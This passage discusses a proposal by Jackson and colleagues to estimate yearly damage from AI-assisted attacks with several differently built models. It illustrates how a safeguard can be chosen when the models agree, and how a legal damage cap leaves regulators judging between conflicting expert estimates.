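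Jackson and colleagues propose building several models with different assumptions and seeing where the results agree. Suppose the yearly damage from AI-assisted attacks is $200 million in one model and $2 billion in another, but the same safeguard prevents the most damage in both. A company could reasonably adopt that safeguard. But if the law capped yearly damage at $1 billion, the company would be complying according to the first model and breaking the law according to the second, and the regulator would have to decide whose experts to believe.
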